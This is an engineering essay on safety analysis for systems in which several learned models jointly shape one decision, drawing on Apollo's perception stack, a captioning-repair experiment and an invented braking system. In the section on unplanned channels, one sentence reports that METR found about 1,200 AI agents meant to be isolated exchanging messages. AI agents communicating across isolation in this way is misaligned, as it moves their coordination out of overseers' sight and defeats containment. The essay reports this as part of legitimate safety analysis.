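# Safety Analysis of Systems in Which Several Learned Components Contribute to One Decision

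## How several learned components come to share one decision

Safety analysis means finding out how a system could cause harm, and what would prevent it, before an accident happens. This is harder when several machine-learned models contribute to one decision, such as whether a car should brake, a scan needs a second look, or a radar track belongs to an enemy aircraft. Each model may do well in its own tests, but the decision can still be wrong because it also depends on how the models' outputs are combined.

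A learned component is one whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing as explicit rules. To build a pedestrian detector, they collect street images, have people draw a box around each pedestrian, and adjust the model's numerical parameters until its boxes match the human ones closely enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification, in place of the written one an ordinary component would have. Some errors will remain because the images may leave gaps, the people drawing boxes make mistakes, and fitting tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A model can also learn to rely on an accidental pattern. In one example from the report, a classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

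Some developers train one model to do a whole task, from camera image to steering angle. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, calls such designs end-to-end and distinguishes them from modular designs, which are built from separate parts, and from hybrids of the two. It classes Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, as modular. Developers divide the work for practical reasons. According to *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020), a model with a single task is simpler to train and validate than one with several, and faster to retrain. Control software can also override an uncertain output, or replace one model with another while the system runs.

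### Four arrangements

In a chain, one component's output becomes the next component's input. Apollo 5.0 reads traffic lights this way, according to the source-code analysis in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020). A stored map supplies the expected position of the light. A detection model draws boxes around the lights in the camera image and gives each box a score. The code then selects one of three recognition models based on the light's shape, and that model assigns probabilities to red, yellow, green and black (an uncertain state). The software records the most probable colour, or black if no probability exceeds 0.5. The recognition model works only on the boxes it receives, so a light that the detection model misses gets no colour.

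Some chains are looser because a later component also receives the original input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an image-captioning system with three stages. A detector lists the objects in a picture, a language model composes 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranking model picks one. The ranking model receives the picture along with the sentences, so it has some evidence that did not pass through the detector.

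Components can also work side by side, with a later step merging their outputs. Apollo combines results from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), because cameras are sensitive to changes in light and lidar data get noisy in complicated scenes. It does this mainly with the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and speed from imperfect measurements. The vehicle architecture shown by the National Academies also merges parallel outputs, but on a larger scale. Eight computer vision components, specialised by sensor and detection task, pass their outputs to fusion and mapping modules that may themselves be learned. Planning components then set the vehicle's path.

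Defence engineers were merging sensor outputs long before they had learned models. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) describes integrated air-defence networks, which connect radars, missiles and command posts. In the most centralised kind, all sensor data go into a single picture of the battle, which a central command uses to direct every weapon. Maier was not writing about machine learning, but if a learned classifier labelled the radar tracks, its mistakes would enter the same picture and reach the weapons through it.

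A third possibility is for one component to propose an output and another, the checker, to accept, alter or reject it. Apollo's traffic-light tracker is a checker written in ordinary code. If the recognition model finds no colour, but the light had a stable colour a moment earlier, the tracker can restore that colour. It also applies the rule that a yellow light does not turn green in the next moment. Checkers may also be learned. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. They add that novelty detection is never perfect, so this kind of checker has its own error rate.

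Finally, one person may receive several recommendations. A radiologist may use one program that sorts incoming scans by urgency and another, from a different maker, that outlines suspicious areas, and must then produce a single reading. The National Academies observe that medical imaging models often have problems when they move from the university hospital that supplied their training data to a hospital with a very different mix of patients. If both programs were trained on data from similar patients, they may be wrong for the same reason, and the radiologist may mistake their agreement for confirmation. The system's combining rule is whatever turns the outputs into one decision, whether that is a fixed rule, another learned model or a person.

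Real products mix these arrangements, and the number of models in a product is a poor guide to how many affect any one decision. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) examined 23 systems with more than one model. In 15, the software or the user chose between alternative models for the same task. Seven systems ran models in sequence, seven used them for unrelated functions, and only two joined them in the more complex way that merging requires. Eight systems showed more than one of these patterns.

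The number of learned models in Apollo depends on whether alternative versions are counted separately. Peng and colleagues found 28 models in version 5.0, covering traffic lights, lanes, obstacles and the prediction of other road users' paths. Four of them are camera-based obstacle detectors, and developers choose among these in a configuration file. Others are lidar models for sensors with 16, 64 or 128 laser beams. Kästner and colleagues give a count of 18 for the diagram in the same study, probably because one box can stand for several versions of a model. Neither figure is extreme, since the perception part of a robot or self-driving car can easily contain more than 30 models, according to *Towards ML Integration* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues, 2024).

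### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Suppose that the images used to train a traffic-light recogniser included almost no lights against a low sun. That gap, and the weakness it left in the model, is a fault, meaning a defect that may lie dormant for years. If the car later approaches a red light that has the sun behind it and the recogniser outputs green, the wrong value is an error. If the tracker overrules it, the driving system as a whole has not failed. A failure occurs when the system no longer does what it should, as when the wrong colour reaches the planning software and the car keeps its speed.

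The car is now heading into a junction against a red light. This is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the crossing traffic. The hazard exists even if the junction is empty, but an analyst who counted only collisions would miss it in that case.

A failure path is the sequence of component outputs and conditions that leads to the hazard. It usually starts with an error, but it need not. For example, a lorry might block the camera's view of a traffic light just as the light changes from green to red. The recogniser correctly outputs "unknown". The tracker, which is designed to restore the last stable colour during brief interruptions, outputs green. The planning software proceeds on green, as intended, and the car enters the junction on red. Every component has done what its developers intended,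 so testing each one separately against its own requirements would not reveal this path.

### Whether to call it a system of systems

Engineers use an older term, "system of systems", for an assembly whose parts are run, owned or changed independently and whose joint behaviour no part produces alone. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, credits Maier with identifying five characteristics of such systems. A driving product with one owner, such as Apollo, has some of these characteristics.

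| Trait | What it means | In a driving product with one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Each part does useful work for someone outside the whole | Largely absent: a traffic-light recogniser alone takes nobody anywhere |
| Managerial independence | Different organisations acquire and run the parts, partly for their own purposes | Absent: the owner can order or refuse any change in the product |
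| Evolutionary development | Parts arrive, change and leave over time, with no finished state | Present |
| Emergent behaviour | The whole does things that no part does alone | Present |
| Geographic distribution | The parts lie far apart and mainly exchange information | Largely absent: most parts travel in one vehicle |

In the 1998 paper, Maier uses only two of the traits, operational and managerial independence, as tests, and a system of systems must have both. *Unique Challenges in System of Systems Analysis, Architecting, and Engineering*, a textbook chapter, traces other traits, including geographic distribution, to his earlier work and that of other writers. Maier argues that distance is the wrong test, since a complex warship can hold an entire integrated air-defence system. Emergent behaviour does not distinguish systems of systems from other systems either, because by the usual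 definition every system does something its components cannot do alone. Maier points out that a personal computer is formally a system of systems on that definition.

Maier counts an air-defence network without a single purchasing or command authority as a system of systems, because its radars and missile batteries can and do operate on their own. He does not count an individual missile, because its motor, body and sensor lack that independence. A self-driving car resembles the missile, so Apollo does not qualify either. SEBoK and Maier also recognise a "directed" type, in which a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, but its parts must still be able to operate independently.

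The test does not cover how developers build and change learned components. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate automated pipeline for Apollo's path-prediction models, which covers data labelling, training, tuning and deployment, and adapts the models to new driving areas. Components also change at different rates. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving systems, reports that Apollo 9.0 uses an adapted CenterPoint network for lidar data, whereas Peng and colleagues had found a different kind of network in version 5.0. The two named lane-detection models, Denseline and DarkSCNN, appear in both accounts. A carmaker may also buy a detector from a supplier that does not disclose its training data. One owner is then responsible for components that different people trained at different times, on data the owner may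 never have seen.

The case for borrowing the term "system of systems" is that the difficulties SEBoK lists for such systems also appear here: parts keep changing on different schedules, fully testing the whole after every change can cost too much, and the whole can behave unpredictably even when engineers understand each part well. Maier's advice to put the most effort into the interfaces also applies, provided that an interface means everything one component may rely on about another, not just the data format.

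The argument against calling a car a system of systems is that the carmaker has authority over the components. Maier holds that wrongly classified systems run into trouble, and he gives the International Space Station as an example of a misfit. Different national agencies built its parts, yet most parts could do little without the others, and the station depended on one Russian component to stay in orbit. The organisation responsible for the whole station had limited means of getting that component delivered on time. A carmaker has more control. It can block an update, make disclosure of the training data a condition of purchase, and pay for more tests. Calling the car a system of systems could suggest that the carmaker lacks these powers, and so excuse it from using them.

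Few people firmly defend the term "system of systems", even in its own field. Maier called it "infelicitous" and thought "collaborative systems" might be better. A talk at the 2016 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) proposed defining it by coupling, meaning how the parts connect and act on one another, and treating independence as secondary. Its conclusions were presented as speculative.

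For a product with one owner, the objection from authority seems decisive. The phrase "separately trained, supplied and updated" describes the cause of the problems with change and testing without implying that nobody is in charge. But the radiologist's two programs come much closer to passing Maier's test, because each has its own maker and works without the other. The hospital may have combined them just by installing both, and nobody may have noticed that there is a joint system to analyse. SEBoK observes that many systems of systems go unrecognised until something makes them significant.

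### An invented braking system

The braking example is an invented system, small enough to calculate with. A car has three learned detectors, one each for camera, lidar and radar data. Each detector outputs whether there is an object ahead, where it is, and how probable the detection is. A learned path predictor uses these outputs to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. A fixed rule then combines the detections with the predicted path and decides whether to brake. The detectors work in parallel, followed by the predictor and then the rule. One manufacturer owns the design, but the detectors come from different suppliers, who retrain them on their own schedules. The system can do harm either by failing to brake for a person in the road or by braking hard for no reason when a lorry is close behind.

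## What the usual interface descriptions leave out

Each connection in the braking example needs a written description so that different suppliers can build the two components it joins. Engineers usually write it as a function signature, a protocol, a signal definition, a data-flow diagram or an object-oriented block with ports, and many projects use several. All five work well for ordinary software. The link from the camera detector to the path predictor shows what they leave out when both components are learned.

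### Five descriptions of one link

A function signature lists the types of a function's inputs and outputs. The camera detector's signature might be `Image -> List[(Position, Probability)]`, meaning that it takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a position and a probability. A compiler can check that the path predictor accepts such a list. In ordinary software, a signature normally comes with a description of what the function should do, which an engineer can use alongside the signature to decide whether an output is wrong. The camera detector has only its training examples in place of that description. If it returns an empty list for an image that contains a pedestrian, the output still has the right type, so type checking would not catch the error.

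The signature does not show for which inputs the camera detector gives a true answer. Its input type, "Image", also covers far more than the detector's operating conditions. It includes images of blizzards and of the inside of a garage. Randomness is not the cause of this problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a learned model as a mapping from a set of possible inputs to a set of possible outputs. Once the model stops learning, the same input always produces the same output, so the detector is a function in the strict sense.

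A protocol sets the order and timing of messages. The camera detector might have to send a list every 50 milliseconds, along with a counter and a checksum, a number that stops matching the message if transmission damages it. The predictor can then discard late or damaged messages, and the car can fall back on lidar and radar. Many breakdowns in ordinary distributed software show up this way, but a learned detector can fail while following the protocol. If a low sun blinds the camera, the detector may send an empty list, on time and with a valid checksum, exactly as it would on an empty road. The designers could add a message for "unable to see", but the detector would then have to detect when the camera is blinded, and it would sometimes get that wrong too.

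A signal definition treats an output as a quantity that changes over time, with a unit, a range, a sampling rate and often an error margin. Such a definition is very useful for an ordinary distance sensor. If the errors in successive readings are independent, for example, averaging several readings gives a more accurate value. For the camera detector's probability, the definition gives a range of 0 to 1 but does not specify what a value of 0.9 means in particular conditions. Suppose the detector gives this value to 1,000 detections, and 752 of the 800 daytime detections (94%) and 148 of the 200 at night (74%) are real objects. In total 900 of the 1,000 are real, so the detector is calibrated on average, but 0.9 is much too high at night. Averaging over time may not help much, because a detector that misses a crouching child in one video frame will probably miss the child in the next, nearly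 identical frame.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), lists the use of bare numbers among the warning signs of poor design. It recommends that a prediction carry information about the model that produced it and about how other components should use it.

A data-flow diagram shows components as boxes and the data between them as arrows. An engineer who plans to change one component can follow the arrows to find what the change might affect, and in ordinary software can usually leave the rest alone. In the braking example, arrows run from the camera detector and the lidar detector to the predictor, but none joins the two detectors, because they exchange no data. They may still share a blind spot, like the radiologist's two programs, if both suppliers bought their labelled street scenes from a company whose staff often overlooked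 people standing partly behind parked cars. A diagram of the running system cannot show this link, because it comes from training that took place months earlier.

An object-oriented block hides a component's inner workings and exposes only certain connection points, called ports. Blocks are central to SysML, a modelling language that systems engineers use to describe whole products. Bock (2013) explains in *Componentization in the Systems Modeling Language* that hiding parts of a component and limiting connections to the exposed parts makes a system simpler to specify. It also makes components easier to replace, because an engineer expects a new block that has the same ports and meets the same specification to work in place of the old one.

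Suppose, however, that the camera detector has always placed objects half a metre too far away. The path predictor's developers trained it on recordings of the detector's output, so it learned to subtract half a metre. The camera supplier then corrects the error and delivers a new version with identical ports. The predictor still subtracts half a metre, so it now places pedestrians nearer than they are. The car brakes earlier than it should, and a lorry close behind could hit it. The block does not record that the predictor relies on the old error, because it describes only what the detector provides. Sculley and colleagues warn more generally that a model that uses a miscalibrated signal has probably fitted itself to the miscalibration, so correcting the signal without notice can do harm.

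### The missing specification

Kästner and colleagues offer an explanation for most of these gaps. A traditional specification lets us decide, for any input, whether the output is correct. Learned components do not have one because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write down the rule they want. For example, nobody has written a rule that separates the pixel patterns that show a pedestrian from those that do not.

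They contrast this with tax software that has three components. One calculates adjusted gross income, roughly the income that counts for tax, another calculates the deductions, and the last writes the text of the tax return. The signatures give as little information as the camera detector's. For example, the income component takes data and returns a whole number. But tax law determines whether that number is right or wrong, so a program that produced correct returns for only 98% of users would have a bug.

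This lets engineers reason about the whole program from its parts. Suppose that the income component gives a correct income for every valid set of data, and the deductions component gives correct deductions for every correct income. An engineer can then conclude, without looking inside either component, that the two together give correct deductions for every valid set of data. Engineers can also tell which component is at fault. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income component, since the deductions component correctly processed the number it received. Correcting the income component can expose an existing bug elsewhere that the old error had hidden.

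For learned components, developers measure how often the outputs are acceptable on a set of test examples. Kästner and colleagues point out that such measurements do not combine in the same way. Suppose the camera detector gives the right position in 95% of test frames, and the path predictor, when it receives right positions, gives the right path in 90%. Multiplying the two gives 85.5% for the pair, which assumes that the components' errors are independent and that a wrong position always spoils the path. Without those assumptions, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It falls to 85% if every wrong position spoils the path and the predictor's errors all fall on frames that the detector got right. The pair could reach 95% if the detector's errors all fall on frames where the predictor would have failed even with right positions, and happen to cancel the predictor's mistakes.

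For the same reason, it can be unclear which component is at fault. Suppose the detector places a cyclist two metres to the left of the true position, and the predictor then predicts that the cyclist will ride down the wrong side of the road. One engineer may blame the detector for the error, and another may blame the predictor for not tolerating it. Neither is mistaken, because nobody has stated how large an error the predictor must tolerate.

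The argument applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. People can disagree about whether a caption suits a picture, but there is usually a fact about whether a person was standing in the road, so each output of the detectors in the braking example can be right or wrong in a fairly ordinary sense. The rest of the argument still holds for these detectors, because nobody expects a detector to be right about every image, and its error rate on a test set does not determine how its errors will affect the predictor's output.

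### Simulated repairs to an image-captioning system

Kästner and colleagues take their main example from an experiment by Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017). *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* examines the captioning system with a detector, a language model and a ranking model, and asks which of the three its designers should improve first. Building better versions of all three to find out would have been expensive, so the researchers had people correct each component's output by hand and then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

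The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from the validation set of MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to score each caption from 1 to 5. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5. The unaltered system produced a satisfactory caption for 57.8% of the images.

Workers added missing objects and activities to the detector's word list and removed wrong ones. They marked sentences from the language model that made no sense or read badly, and the researchers deleted these from the candidates. For the ranking model, workers looked at the picture and chose the best of the ten highest-ranked captions. Other tasks then collected new ratings of the results.

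| Output corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The paper gives the gains as 18%, 3% and 27%, which are relative increases in the number of satisfactory captions. The 27% for the ranking model is a rise from 57.8% to 73.6% of images.

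The results pointed to the ranking model as the best place to start, although the system's designers had assumed it was the detector. This does not mean that the ranking model is the worst of the three components, since a correction at the last stage goes straight into the final caption, while a corrected word list still has to pass through two imperfect models. The low figure for the language model shows little about how much a better one would help, because the workers could only have bad sentences removed, not write better ones. Nushi and colleagues concluded that improvements to the detector would need to be accompanied by a more capable language model.

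One of the images shows why blame was hard to assign. The system captioned it "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had turned the listed words into an odd sentence, which it placed 108th of its 500 candidates. The ranking model had then chosen that sentence despite the low score for "blender". Any of the three components could have prevented the bad caption, but the system's design didn't make any one of them responsible for doing so.

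The other picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector's list wrongly included "computer", and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. The researchers then fully corrected the detector's output by removing "computer" and raising the scores of the correct words to 1.0, but the caption got worse. It now described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. According to the paper, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and so produced a sentence with a human wearer.

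The averages may show a similar effect. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects gave 69.1%, slightly more than the 68.0% from correcting both. These differences, seven and eleven images in a thousand, are small enough to be noise in the ratings. But the paper also has examples of how a correct activity could make a caption worse, such as "A woman holding an office", which the language model produced from a corrected list.

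In most cases, then, better components made a better system. The gains from the three separate corrections add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by making all three together. That could somewhat reassure a designer concerned with average caption quality, but not a safety analyst, because a correction that helps on average may introduce a new failure in a rare case, and that failure may hurt someone. The interface descriptions would not reveal such a failure, since all three components had the same signatures before and after every correction.

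### Components that come to depend on each other

The captioning system came from a research competition, whereas Sculley and colleagues describe what they had seen in machine learning systems in daily use, focusing on the cost of maintaining them. They use the term "entanglement" for the way a learned model mixes its inputs. If one input changes, the weight the model should give all the others may change too, and the same goes for training settings and the choice of data. They sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

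The same problem can arise when several models run side by side and their outputs are combined, even though each can be retrained alone. Sculley and colleagues argue that such combinations often work well because the models make different mistakes, and that improving one model can remove this advantage. In the braking example, suppose that the camera and lidar detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, that only two pedestrians are missed by both, and that the car fails to brake only when both detectors miss. The camera supplier then delivers a version that misses just 10, but the lidar detector also misses five of those 10. The camera detector now misses half as many pedestrians as before, but the car fails to brake for five people instead of two.

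Engineers can also create a dependency on purpose by training one model to correct the output of another. This is often quicker than retraining the original. If they later train a third model to correct the second, the result may be what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system less accurate.

Other dependencies arise without the owner's knowledge. A model's predictions often end up in a log file or on a shared data channel, where other teams start using them. Sculley and colleagues call these users undeclared consumers. In the braking example, the headlamp engineers might use the camera detector's output to dim the beams whenever it reports a pedestrian, so as not to dazzle anyone, without telling the people who drew the braking system's data-flow diagram. Dimmer light makes the next image darker, and the detector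 may lose the pedestrian it has just found. The detector's output now affects its own input by changing the light on the road, and neither team's documents show this loop.

Ordinary software has hidden dependencies too, but compilers and related tools can find most of the places where one piece of code uses another. Tools that do the same for data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output, so that every consumer has to request it. They also recommend keeping a frozen version of a signal until its users have checked the new one, although the frozen version becomes outdated in the meantime. The paper gives no figures on how often these problems occur, so it is better evidence that they exist than that they are common.

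### Weak specifications in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues are careful not to exaggerate the contrast with ordinary software. In practice, most software specifications are informal and cover only part of a component's behaviour, if they exist at all. The difference, in their view, is that engineers could write a proper specification for ordinary software if a dispute required it. Even a proper specification does not guarantee that components will work together.

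When telephone companies added features to their networks, they found that features could each work as designed and still conflict when combined. Call forwarding and call waiting both respond to a call that arrives while the line is busy, so it is unclear what should happen when a customer has both. Researchers call this the feature interaction problem and have studied it since at least the 1990s. Kästner and colleagues give a more recent example from WordPress, a program for publishing websites. One add-on replaces "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather marker. Some interactions happen entirely outside the software, as when a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window all affect the temperature of one room.

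Engineers cope with this by testing the assembled system as well as its parts, inspecting pairs of features for conflicts, and isolating components from one another, as Android does by keeping each app out of the others' files. They also build in a default for settling conflicts they didn't foresee. If several functions of a car output different target speeds, for instance, the car can use the lowest. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the ranking model in the captioning system does a similar job, except that it learned from examples how to settle conflicts.

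Others see even less that is new. *Modeling in Advanced Systems Engineering*, an essay published by the German university RWTH Aachen and taken from editorials by Gray and Rumpe, argues that software engineers have long known that software is never completely correct and that systems must absorb its errors. It describes an AI component as "just another type of unreliable component", though one that needs specific precautions.

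This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learned components make safety analysis impossible, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to choose the precautions. Taking the lowest speed works because slower is nearly always safer in that setting. The braking example has no option that is nearly always safer, since braking hard for no reason can cause a collision with the lorry behind. Absorbing an error also requires something in the system to detect it, and an empty list from a blinded camera looks normal. Once the WordPress developers have found the conflict between the two add-ons, they can set the order in which these run, whereas a conflict between a detector and a predictor may disappear or be replaced by a different one the next time either is retrained.

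### Adding the missing facts to SysML

Some criticism of SysML blocks may be about how people use them. *SysML V2*, a description by OMG, the standards body responsible for the language, presents it as a way to specify requirements, behaviour, analysis and verification as well as structure. An engineer could give the camera detector's block a requirement that limits how many pedestrians the detector may miss at night.

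However, support for uncertain values has lagged. OMG's request for proposals for version 2 required a way to give a quantity a probability distribution instead of a single value. Seidewitz (2023) reported in an issue filed with OMG, *Add capability to specify accuracy, uncertainty or tolerance for numerical values*, that the submitted specification did not meet this requirement. The issue was still open in June 2025.

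*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) proposes an extension based on a separate OMG standard for describing uncertainty. An engineer can use it to mark part of a model as uncertain, record why, and link the uncertainty to its possible effects. One example, an adaptive cruise control with radar, lidar and cameras, is similar to the braking system. Its model marks the radar as a source of uncertainty because something might block it. If that happens, the decision-making part of the system does not receive the radar's signal, and the model records a high risk of collision.

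They applied the extension to seven existing models and marked 91 sources of uncertainty. Of these, 87 were classed as non-determinism, mostly about whether a part or a connection was working. Only two, the lidar and the cameras of the cruise control, concerned data too imprecise to capture what was there. The extension also has a category for uncertainty about content, which they used for the diameter of a car's wheels. An engineer could probably use it to record that the camera detector's reports are less reliable at night. But a learned detector's most dangerous messages arrive normally, and the examples mostly treat uncertainty as a matter of whether a message arrives.

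Other proposals deal with learned components more directly. In *IDDMBSE* (2026), a framework for designing autonomous machines with SysML, learned components come with their own training data and uncertainty profiles. *Enhancing software product lines with machine learning components* (2025) argues that it makes little sense to record a learned component's features as either present or absent, and recommends a quality profile for each feature instead. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) proposes that developers state requirements as thresholds, such as minimum accuracy or limits on calibration error, and use an agreed set of test examples as a specification they can run.

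A test set of this kind partly answers Kästner and colleagues. It lets a customer reject a delivery, and it gives both suppliers the same definition of success. But it defines what is correct only for the examples it contains, and a threshold still permits some errors without specifying which ones. Two camera detectors could both pass with 95%, one missing pedestrians at random and the other missing nearly everyone in a wheelchair. A notation can have a place for such facts, but somebody still has to discover them, and a supplier may not want to disclose them.

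### One model instead of several

A developer could also avoid internal interfaces by training a single end-to-end model. Kästner and colleagues observe that people divide ordinary software into parts because nobody can keep all of it in mind at once. Learning algorithms have no such limit. Developers split up a learning task mainly to build in what they already know about it or to reuse existing models. In the captioning competition, some entrants divided the task and others trained one model.

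A single end-to-end driving model would have no camera detector whose correction could upset a path predictor, but it would also have no list of detected objects for an engineer to examine after a near miss. If the model steers towards a cyclist, the engineer can see the input images and the steering command, but may have no direct way to tell whether the model failed to detect the cyclist or mispredicted the cyclist's path. The experiment of Nushi and colleagues required separate components whose inputs and outputs people could understand, because otherwise the workers would have had nothing to correct.

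Developers of self-driving cars in 2026 disagree about the trade-off between separate models and a single end-to-end model, although many have settled on something in between. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, sets out its position in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It has moved away from separate small models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, an arrangement it calls "modular spaghetti" and considers impossible to maintain at scale, and now prefers a few large models. But it rejects a pure end-to-end design, arguing that engineers cannot easily see how such a model reaches its decisions, and it has added a separate system that checks every path the driving software proposes. According to the French article *GPT-6 Astra boucle un parcours de près de 130 m*, Waymo has built an end-to-end model called EMMA but uses it only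 for research, not in its taxis.

*Waymo contro Tesla*, an article on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, treats Waymo's post as an attack on Tesla, though the post does not name Tesla. The article also quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who maintains that cameras alone are enough for safe driving. The dispute is about sensors, and a company could take either side whether its system uses one model or many.

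Developers also disagreed at a Japanese industry meeting on end-to-end driving on 29 September 2026, according to Nikkei Business Special's sponsored report, *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026). Turing, a Japanese company, described test vehicles in which a single model handles everything from camera images to control. The chip maker NVIDIA presented a design in which a conventional driving system and a newer learned one each propose a path, and a further layer chooses between them. A speaker from the consultancy PwC said that most developers now combine end-to-end models with hand-written safety rules. The companies have products and services to sell, so the report is better evidence of what they are building than of how safe it is.

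Carmakers are buying learned driving systems from outside suppliers. The London company Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and is seeking carmakers as customers (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). In September, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's system into production cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026). For a carmaker that buys such a system, the most important interface may be the one between that system and the rest of the car.

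The Waymo and NVIDIA designs have fewer internal interfaces than Apollo, but each keeps at least one that matters for safety, where a component checks the paths that a learned model proposes. Waymo's checker is also based on AI, and Waymo describes it as independent. But its interface signature, which could be as simple as a path in and an acceptance or rejection out, would not show whether the checker was trained on the same recordings as the driving models and fails in the same situations.

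## Mapping the influences on the decision and recording each interface

It is better to start from the decision, ask what could change it, and repeat the question for each influence found. An analyst who starts from the components will mostly find the links that their designers intended.

### Tracing back from the brake command

In the braking example, the three detections, the predicted path and the thresholds in the fixed rule can all directly change the decision whether to brake. So can any other function with access to the brakes, such as stability control. The analyst then identifies what each of these depends on. The camera detector's output depends on the image and the model's parameters. The image depends on the light, the weather, the lens and the software that compresses the picture. The parameters depend on the training images and the boxes that people drew on them. They often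 also depend on a base model, which is a general-purpose model that someone else trained and the supplier adapted to street scenes.

Every answer leads to more questions, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. A workable one is to stop at anything the manufacturer can neither change nor inspect, such as rain, and list it as a condition the system has to handle. If a supplier has said nothing about its training data, the manufacturer can still press for an answer, so that branch should stay on the map, labeled "unknown".

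The places where branches meet deserve the most attention. If the branches behind the camera and lidar detectors both lead back to the same labelling company, that shared source is a possible reason for the two detectors to fail together, and the analyst needs measurements to find out whether they do.

### Links outside the data flow

Many of these meeting points are missing from a data-flow diagram. Components may share a sensor, a clock, a power supply or a processor. In *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Ozkaya (2021) lists shared resources among the causes of unexpected failures when engineers neglect the system as a whole. If one processor runs all three detectors and the lidar detector needs more computing time in a crowded street, the camera detector's results may arrive late in the scenes with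 the most pedestrians.

Training can connect components that never exchange data. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a simulated cruise control with two learned models, one to find the car ahead and one to find the lane markings. They fine-tuned both on the same simulated images, so if those images left out a kind of weather, neither model would be fine-tuned for it. A shared base model or supplier can have a similar effect, even if the training images differ.

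Components can also be linked through their physical surroundings. One test case in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind. Strong wind tilts the drone, and its visual position estimate gets worse because the software loses track of features on the ground. The wind also makes the drone follow its steering commands less accurately. Position errors and steering errors therefore tend to grow together, although neither causes the other. In the braking example, hard braking tips the car's nose down and shifts the view of every forward-facing sensor, so the decision to brake changes the evidence for the next decision.

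Past decisions can also affect future training. The National Academies argue that a system in an open world, where new kinds of object keep appearing, needs an "outer loop" in which engineers collect examples of whatever is new and retrain the models. Suppose that the car uploads a recording each time it brakes hard. The manufacturer will receive recordings of correct stops and false alarms, but none of pedestrians whom the system missed and the car passed without braking. Retraining on these recordings could reduce false alarms without reducing misses, and could even make misses more common. Ozkaya points out that tools for automatic retraining and deployment rest on the assumption that new training data should be treated like the original data. That assumption fails here because the old model helped to select the new data.

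Some channels are unplanned, as when the headlamp software reads the camera detector's output. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. The map should therefore include every file, network and memory area that a component could reach, whether or not anyone intended it to.

For the braking example, the search might produce these entries:

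| Influence | What it can affect | How the analyst could find it |
|---|---|---|
| One company labelled both suppliers' street scenes | Blind spots of the camera and lidar detectors | Ask each supplier who drew the boxes |
| One processor runs all three detectors | Delays in their results | Play back a crowded scene and measure the delays |
| Hard braking tips the nose of the car down | The view of every forward-facing sensor | Record raw sensor data during emergency stops on a test track |
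| The car uploads recordings only after hard braking | The next version of each detector | Ask why each recording entered the training data |
| The headlamps dim when the camera detector reports a pedestrian | The camera's next image | Search for every program that reads the detector's output |

### Two published aids

SafeSoS is a process for documenting a system of systems before its safety analysis. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Muram and Punnekkat divide the work into three levels and suggest whom to consult at each. The macro level covers the boundary of the whole system, its surroundings, its typical uses and the possible losses, ranked by how critical they are. The team gathers this information by interviewing stakeholders and brainstorming with developers. The meso level covers the constituent systems and their interactions, and the team consults system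 designers and safety engineers about these. The micro level describes one constituent system in detail, with help from its developers. Each level has separate parts for structure and behaviour.

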